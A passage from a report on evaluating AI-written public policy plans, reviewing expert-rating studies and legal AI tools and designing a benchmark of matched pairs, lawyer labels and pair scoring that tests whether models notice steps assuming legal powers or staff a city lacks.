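Some of the 24 experts whom Carvão and colleagues interviewed warned that a policy's effects depend on funding and enforcement as well as its wording, and one suggested adding enforcement to every set of criteria. With the present method, that would only show that a bill mentions enforcement. This is a limit rather than an error, since the researchers present the tool as a way to compare priorities, not to assess effectiveness.

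Other frameworks use more relevant criteria. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined five American proposals for governing advanced AI. Its questions included who receives tasks and is "able to play a role". In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), experts assess the cost of implementing each policy separately from its benefits. A separate cost score would make an unaffordable step harder to overlook when the goal is attractive, but it would not reveal a missing legal power.

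The six main studies differ most in what the rater compares a proposal with. The table applies each approach to step 1 of the Northport plan.

| Study | What the rater compares the text with | Would it reveal that the department cannot order heat pumps? |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and colleagues | Evidence from a report and a human recommendation | Only if the rater already knows |
| Ke and colleagues | A research article and two rival proposals | Only if the rater already knows and comments on it |
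| Le Coz and colleagues | Three other policies | No, a ranking gives no reasons |
| Wu and colleagues | A scientific paper | Very unlikely |
| Lucau and Voicu | An official memorandum | Only if the memorandum covers the power |
| Carvão and colleagues | Definitions of policy subjects | No |

### How far raters agree

Only one of the three studies with human raters reports a figure for agreement between raters. In the homelessness study, the experts from Johannesburg and South Bend ranked policies in ten scenarios that were not tied to any city, and they chose the same policy first in four of them. Each scenario had four options, so two people choosing at random would agree on at least four scenarios about 22% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence of shared judgment.

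Their full rankings agreed even less. Le Coz and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and 0 for unrelated ones. The two experts' tau was 0.07, so they put about 53.5% of policy pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Because the experts agreed so little, a model's score depends heavily on which expert it is compared with. On those same ten scenarios, GPT-4.1 matched the South Bend expert's first choice 60% of the time and the Johannesburg expert's only 20%. The researchers suggest that the two experts may have disagreed because each had their own city in mind. If so, adding a second expert from each city would better test whether local knowledge leads people to the same answer.

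Edwards and colleagues describe the agreement between their raters as relatively low but do not give a number. They write that five experts rated each recommendation, yet one of their analyses averages the scores of only two, so it is not clear how many experts' ratings each result is based on. Ke and colleagues report no measure of agreement.

Without such a figure, a pass rate is difficult to interpret. If two raters each answered "actionable" 60% of the time but chose the recommendations at random, they would still agree on

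0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

or 52% of them. Two raters who agreed on 55% would therefore be doing hardly better than chance.

High agreement among the raters would not prove that they had correctly judged the institution's powers either, because five experts could all approve the heat pump order without checking Northport's housing code.

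## How to build a test of whether a plan can be carried out

The experts who rated AI-written policy advice relied mostly on what they already knew. A stricter test would check each step of a plan against the law and staff of a particular place, and lawyers would decide the correct answers beforehand. No published benchmark appears to do this.

*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,304 papers about tests of AI agents to find any that would suit government work. The criteria were realistic public-sector tasks, linked as they would be in a real process, and scores for cost and fairness as well as success. None of the papers met all of them. The review covered only agents and dates from January 2026, so it could have missed tests of written plans or more recent tests.

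Three other recent benchmarks cover related subjects, but a model could do well on all of them without checking whether a public body has the power that a plan gives it. *MÖVE* (2026) covers tasks in German public administration, such as summarising documents and answering questions. *PolicyLLM* (2026) tests how well models understand Chinese and American policies. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) has models judge whether claims are faithful to research reports.

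The design below therefore borrows from neighbouring fields. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately, but nobody seems to have tried them together.

### The nearest published test

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI research tools can tell which American states have particular rules on unemployment insurance. One of its 40 types of question is about whether a state has the power to recover overpaid food stamps by deducting the debt from the recipient's unemployment benefit.

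Alabama law lets the state deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefit, but Alaska law does not. The AI survey tool from Westlaw, a legal database, returned yes for both states. For Alaska it cited laws on recovering food-stamp debts and on child support, neither of which allows the deduction. The tool made similar mistakes for 20 states. STARA, a research tool from Stanford, made one such mistake when it treated a Michigan law about sharing food-stamp information as a power to deduct. A reviewer who approved the heat pump order in Northport because the health department deals with housing would be making the same mistake.

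The table gives the results for all 1,647 questions.

| Tool | Correct answers | Existing rules found | "Yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling the answer key. STARA gave 181 apparently wrong "yes" answers, but in 135 of them it had found a real provision that the lawyers had missed. With those corrected, STARA answered 92% of the questions correctly. Afane and colleagues did not check all the other tools' errors in the same way, so its corrected score cannot be fairly compared with the others in the table.

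Their test covers one field of law and leaves out staff and money. It also uses direct questions about whether a power exists, which the writer and reader of a plan may both fail to ask.

### Writing a plan and finding faults in one

The test should score a model separately on two skills: writing plans that don't assume powers an institution lacks, and finding such assumptions in someone else's plans.

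To test fault-finding, researchers give the model a finished plan and ask which steps the named bodies cannot carry out. Researchers know the right answers before the test starts, so a program can score the model's answers. Some plans should contain faults that arose naturally, like the missing zone in Kingsland's ordinance, because faults that researchers insert may be easier to spot.

To test how well a model writes plans, evaluators give it only a goal, such as warmer rented homes in Northport. Someone then has to examine the steps it proposes, which makes this test slower and more expensive. The score also has to include whether the plan could reach its goal, because otherwise a model could pass by proposing almost nothing.

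Researchers should run both tests with the relevant law in the prompt, and again with only a search tool. If a model does well with the law in the prompt but badly with only the search tool, it can probably apply the law but does not look it up reliably. A city that buys such a model would benefit from putting its municipal code in the prompt.

### Fixing the place, the date and the powers

Each item has to name a place. If it mentions only "the health department", a wrong answer may just mean that the model assumed a different country. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts that didn't mention a country, on subjects such as unemployment insurance. When they told the models to give one answer, 74.5% of the responses to English prompts assumed American institutions, and 53.3% of the responses to Chinese prompts assumed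 Chinese ones.

Each item also needs a date, because legal codes keep rules that no longer apply. Michigan's code still contains a formula for benefit years that began before October 2000. STARA counted it as one of Michigan's methods, and the question had not specified whether expired rules should count. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by saving a copy of the law as of one date and stating that date in every item.

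People building the test then need a list of the bodies that exist, which can be hard to get. In 2024 a civil grand jury found that San Francisco had no complete list of its own commissions, and estimates ranged from 115 to 135. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Law?*, ran STARA over the city's code and 15,833 resolutions. It found all 111 commissions on the list they used for comparison, and 33 more. When they checked a sample of 50 results, 94% were right, so a few of the 33 may be mistakes. The San Francisco City Attorney's Office says in *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* that the search helped with a ballot measure voters had passed in 2024.

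San Francisco's code and resolutions run to nearly 16 million words, so researchers with a modest budget could choose a small town, or a single field such as rented housing. They should include regulations and official guidance as well as statutes. Utah, Oregon and Nevada let unemployed people look for part-time work under rules that are not in their statutes, and STARA missed those rules because it searched only statutes.

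For each power, the researchers record who holds it, what act it allows, what the act applies to, any conditions, the enabling provision and the dates when it was in force. Scholars who study rules already have a scheme for this, called institutional grammar, which splits a rule into an actor, a permission or duty, an action, the conditions and the penalty for breaking it (*Governance in Practice*, 2026). The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020) separates rules that set something up from rules about conduct. Test builders need both, because a file containing only rules about conduct would omit the ordinance that created an ombudsman.

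### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two items that differ only in whether the power exists. The easiest way to make one is to keep the step the same and change the file of laws and staff that comes with it. These Northport pairs cover a missing body, a missing power and a lack of capacity:

| Step in both versions | File that makes it faulty | File that makes it sound |
|---|---|---|
| The tenants' ombudsman fines landlords who ignore a valid notice | The city has no ombudsman | An ordinance created the office with power to fine, and the council has filled it |
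| The health department orders landlords to fit heat pumps | The department may inspect homes and issue notices | The department may also order heating works, including heat pumps |
| Inspectors visit 12,000 homes in 60 working days | The department has six inspectors | The department has 50 inspectors |

Fifty inspectors could make 15,000 visits in that time, which leaves a fifth of their capacity for illness and second visits. Forty inspectors could make exactly the 12,000 visits needed, but a housing manager could reasonably call that plan impossible because it leaves no spare capacity.

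The faulty files should contain near misses, which are provisions that grant a power similar to the one the plan needs. In one file, the department might have the power to order repairs to a broken boiler but not a new heating system. Without such provisions, a model could pass just by checking whether the file mentions the department and heating, and the Alaska answers suggest that tools do something like this.

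Invented law gives researchers full control, and no model can have memorised it. A test should also include some real law, because real law is messier. Alabama and Alaska form one real pair. Another could come from the United Kingdom, where, as *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) notes, Scotland runs its own health service but the UK Parliament keeps control of medical device regulation. The step "The Scottish Parliament changes the safety rules for AI diagnostic devices" would be faulty, but the same step with the UK Parliament would be sound. The two bodies in a real pair also differ in other ways. For example, a model may know more about one than the other. Using many pairs from many places reduces this problem but does not remove it.

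Researchers need believable names for bodies that do not exist. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) uses more than 60,000 invented terms and names, made by recombining parts of real ones, including legal terms such as "reversion nullius". It excludes any that appeared in a huge collection of web pages, books and papers. That filter would not suit a test of assumed powers, because it would remove names such as "tenants' ombudsman", which are useful because such an office could exist somewhere else. Researchers should instead check each name against the city's own list of bodies.

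This also makes the items harder for a model that can search the web. Jung and Gonen noticed that searching often helps chatbots reject invented names, probably because the search finds nothing. But a search for a tenants' ombudsman could return real offices in other cities.

The test also needs openly proposed powers, or a model could do well by flagging every power that does not yet exist.

| Step | The city has no power to cap charges | The city has that power |
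|---|---|---|
| The council caps heating charges | Faulty | Sound |
| The council asks the state legislature for power to cap heating charges | Sound | Sound, but unnecessary |

If "asks" appeared only in sound steps, though, a model could learn to look for that word. So some faulty items should have the council ask a body that cannot grant the power, such as its own health department. In others, the council could ask the legislature for the power but start capping charges before it replies.

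Models can help draft test items, but people have to check them. Abdurahaman and colleagues tried to generate their claims automatically and had to make substantial corrections.

### Labels from administrative lawyers

Two lawyers who specialise in the powers of public bodies should separately label every step "authorised", "not authorised" or "disputed", without knowing which answer the item's author intended. For each step, they cite the provision or list the places searched. A third lawyer looks at the disagreements. For items about staff and workload, somebody who has managed that kind of service is a better judge than a lawyer.

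The researchers then report how far the lawyers agreed before the third one stepped in. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two lawyers each call half the steps faulty and agree on 92% of them. They would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.84. A kappa near zero would mean the answer key was close to guesswork.

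Lawyers who agree can still miss provisions, as the Department of Labor's lawyers did, partly because states describe the same rule in very different words. When several models' answers contradict a label and cite the same provision, the lawyers should recheck the label. They should also recheck a random sample of labels that no model's answer contradicted, because otherwise they would find only the mistakes that models are good at finding.

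Labelling is likely to be the main cost. At half an hour per step, two lawyers who each label both steps in 200 pairs would need 400 hours in total, not including time to discuss the hard ones.

### An automated checker

A program could do some of this work on real plans, and the test would show how far to trust it. Take a plan for Alaska with the step "The unemployment agency deducts food-stamp debts from people's benefit". The checker would work like this:

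1. **Extract the parts.** The actor is the unemployment agency, the act is deducting, and the object is food-stamp debts. If the step names no actor, the checker asks for one.
2. **Look up the actor.** The checker makes sure that the agency exists on the date in question.
3. **Retrieve the provisions.** It collects every rule that might give the power, together with the definitions and cross-references that the rule depends on.
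4. **Compare each part.** A law on recovering food-stamp debts concerns the right debt but does not allow this deduction. A law on child support concerns a different debt.
5. **Check the conditions.** If a provision fits, the checker lists its conditions, such as a notice or a hearing, and looks for an earlier step that meets each one.
6. **Check the capacity.** It compares the hours of work with the staff available, and reports this result separately from the legal one.
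7. **Answer.** It returns "authorised", "not authorised" or "cannot tell", and quotes the text it relied on.
8. **Update the file.** If the step validly creates an office or a power, the checker adds it before reading the next step. If the step only asks for a power, nothing changes.

For Alaska, the answer should be "not authorised" if the search covered every source that could grant the power. If the checker had read only the statutes, "cannot tell" would be more accurate, because a regulation might grant it.

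The third part of the routine is harder than a keyword search. Surani and colleagues give the example of a federal provision about moving staff to "the Corporation". It makes sense only with a definition elsewhere in the code, which identifies the Corporation as the US International Development Finance Corporation. STARA attaches such definitions, along with headings and the opening words of any list, to each provision before a model reads it.

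The comparison also needs a rule format that can express powers, because a checker that recorded only what officials are permitted to do could approve an order with no legal force. *eFLINT*, a formal language for writing norms, is one such format. According to *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025), eFLINT's designers wanted it to represent institutional power as well as permissions, prohibitions and duties.

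Asking about one power at a time probably also helps. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* tested older models and found that chatbots' answers about benefits scored 62% for completeness when the question covered one condition and 40% when it covered all the conditions at once.

### How well models turn legal text into rules

The checker depends on an accurate file of powers, which somebody has to produce from legal prose. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes Policy-to-Tests, a system built for a similar job. It splits a document into passages and can filter out those unlikely to contain a rule. A language model then records each rule's actor, conditions, exceptions, requirement and source in a fixed form. Separate model calls look for mistakes and repair them, and the system merges duplicates.

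They tried it on part of the EU's AI Act, American medical privacy rules, a US government framework for AI risk and Microsoft's internal AI standard. All four cost about $20 to process, and each took between half an hour and three hours. They estimate that experienced people would need roughly 32 to 51 hours for the same rules.

Policy-to-Tests was cheap to run, but it missed many rules. It found a rule in 55% of the relevant passages of the AI Act and in 71 to 76% of those in the other documents. In a separate comparison of settings, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini covered 89 to 94% of passages. It named at least one correct actor in 66% of cases with the steps for finding and repairing mistakes, and in 54% without them. Human annotators also had difficulty with actors. On scales where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.83 on whether a passage contained a rule but only 0.63 on whom the rule applied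 to.

A missed passage is a serious error in a file of powers. If the file lacks the provision that lets Northport's health department inspect homes, the checker will flag every home inspection by the department as unauthorised. If the file omitted a quarter of the city's powers, the checker could wrongly flag about a quarter of the sound steps that rely on city powers.

Policy-to-Tests also looks for duties and prohibitions, not powers. Its optional filter gives less weight to definitions, although a definition can decide which homes or landlords a power covers. Datla and colleagues report that the system can blur the difference between "may", "should" and "shall". That could make a file of powers unreliable, because "the department may order repairs" gives the department a power, and changing "may" to "shall" adds a duty. The system also has trouble with cross-references and with exceptions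 inside other exceptions, which are common in city codes.

Anyone building a checker could still reuse the method's fixed form, its link from each rule to its source, and its repair step. But the form needs a field for powers, and lawyers need to measure the method's accuracy again on real municipal law. Digital Government Hub reached a similar view of benefits rules, finding that models did better when the logic was simple and that people still had to review the results.

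### Scoring by pairs

A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both versions correctly. This rule keeps a model from raising its score by objecting more often, which was the weakness of many methods for catching false presuppositions.

| Behaviour | Single items correct | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to every step | 50% | 0% |
| Accepts every step | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
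| Catches 70% of faults, with 10% false alarms | 80% | 60–70% |

The last row gives a range because the pair score depends on whether the mistakes fall in the same pairs. If the mistakes are independent, the score is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%.

"Cannot tell" earns no credit when the lawyers agreed on an answer, so a model cannot score well by always giving it. The researchers should still report how often each model answers "cannot tell", since that does less harm than a confident mistake.

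The writing test can also use pairs. The model receives the same request twice, once with a file in which the health department can order heating works and once with a file in which it cannot. The model fails the pair if it uses the power when the department lacks it, or if it asks the legislature for the power when the city already has it. Both plans must also have a realistic chance of making homes warmer.

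### When faults are rare

Half the items in a matched test are faulty, which is probably far more than in real plans. Suppose a city checks 1,000 steps, of which 50 are faulty, with a checker that catches 70% of faults and has a false alarm rate of 10%:

50 × 0.70 = 35 true flags

950 × 0.10 = 95 false flags

35 / (35 + 95) ≈ 27%

Only about one flag in four would be right, even though the same checker judges 80% of single items correctly in the balanced test. It would also miss 15 faulty steps. An official who checked the first ten flags would probably find seven or eight false alarms, and might stop reading the flags.

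Lowering the false alarm rate improves the share of flags that are right more than catching every fault does. A checker that caught all 50 faults but raised 95 false alarms would be right in 34% of its flags. If it caught only 35 faults but cut its false alarm rate from 10% to 2%, it would raise 19 false alarms, and 65% of its flags would be right. With 35 faults caught, half the flags would be right at a false alarm rate of about 3.7%.

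The figure of 50 in 1,000 is only an illustration, so researchers should publish the detection rate and the false alarm rate along with the pair score. A city that has checked a sample of its own drafts can then redo the calculation with its own figure.

If a checker has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each step, independently of the others, it has a 65% chance of flagging at least one step in a sound ten-step plan. If it failed every plan with a flagged step, it would reject most good plans of that length.

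### How many pairs to use

With 200 pairs and a score of 70%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.064

or about 6 percentage points, so the model's true score probably lies between 64% and 76%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. If the researchers divide the 200 pairs evenly between missing bodies, missing powers and lack of capacity, the margin for each group is about 11 points. A test of that size could show that a model is far worse at missing powers than at arithmetic, but not that it is slightly worse.

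The formula assumes the pairs are independent. Twenty pairs that all depend on the same section of the same legal code provide much less information than twenty from different places. To compare two models, researchers should give both the same pairs and look at those where only one succeeded, which is more precise than comparing two separate margins.

Rystrøm and colleagues' call for scores on cost and fairness also applies here. To measure cost, the researchers can count both the price of running the model and the time officials spend on its false alarms. To measure fairness, they can compare scores for large cities and small towns. Surani and colleagues note that the main legal databases do not routinely include local codes, so residents of a small town could easily get a less reliable checker.

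### Objections to the test

Laws change, so an answer key goes out of date. Dating every item keeps the key correct for that date, but a model that has learned a newer law may then lose marks for applying it. Including the dated law in the prompt largely solves this. Amendments also provide natural pairs of test items, with the same step judged under the law before and after the change. The research team would need to pay lawyers to update the items, perhaps once a year, and keep some items unpublished to keep them out of training data.

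Lawyers disagree about whether institutions have some powers. Leaving out the steps that depend on those powers removes the hardest part of the test and makes the work look easier than it is. It is better to score these steps separately, with "cannot tell" as the right answer, and to publish how many there were. The model's reason matters as well as its answer, since it might answer "cannot tell" because it failed to find the provision that the lawyers are arguing about.

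A model acting as judge may also share the blind spots of the model that wrote the plan. If both assume that health departments can order building works, the judge will pass the plan. Using a judge from another company may not help much. Wang and Suresh found that all seven models they tested, American and Chinese, tended to assume American institutions for English prompts and Chinese ones for Chinese prompts. They used human annotators partly because a model judge might have reintroduced the same assumptions.

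The fault-finding test avoids this problem because its answers are fixed. For the writing test, a model could first check each plan against the city's law, and lawyers could then review a random sample, including plans that the model passed. The model judge should also take the fault-finding test. Jung and Gonen compared their model judge with four people on 120 responses and found that it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. But that judge only had to decide whether a response had declined to answer, which is much easier than deciding whether a power exists.

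Finally, a model may behave quite differently when researchers tell it to look for faults than when an official asks it for a plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated about 3% of invented terms as real when Jung and Gonen asked directly whether the terms existed, but 35% when they asked what the terms meant. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, on its low reasoning setting, the figures were 4% and 55%. The scope of a request can also matter. Afane and colleagues put 24 questions to Lexis+ AI twice, once in a survey of all the states and once for three states at a time, and half the answers changed.

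To test whether a model notices missing powers without being told to look for them, researchers can give it the same plans with three different instructions. The first is to check whether each body has the power it needs, the second is to review the plan generally, and the third is only to turn the plan into a timetable. With the third, researchers count how often the model mentions, unprompted, that a step is impossible. A city choosing a drafting tool should give this result the most weight, because the timetable instruction is closest to what a busy official would ask for.
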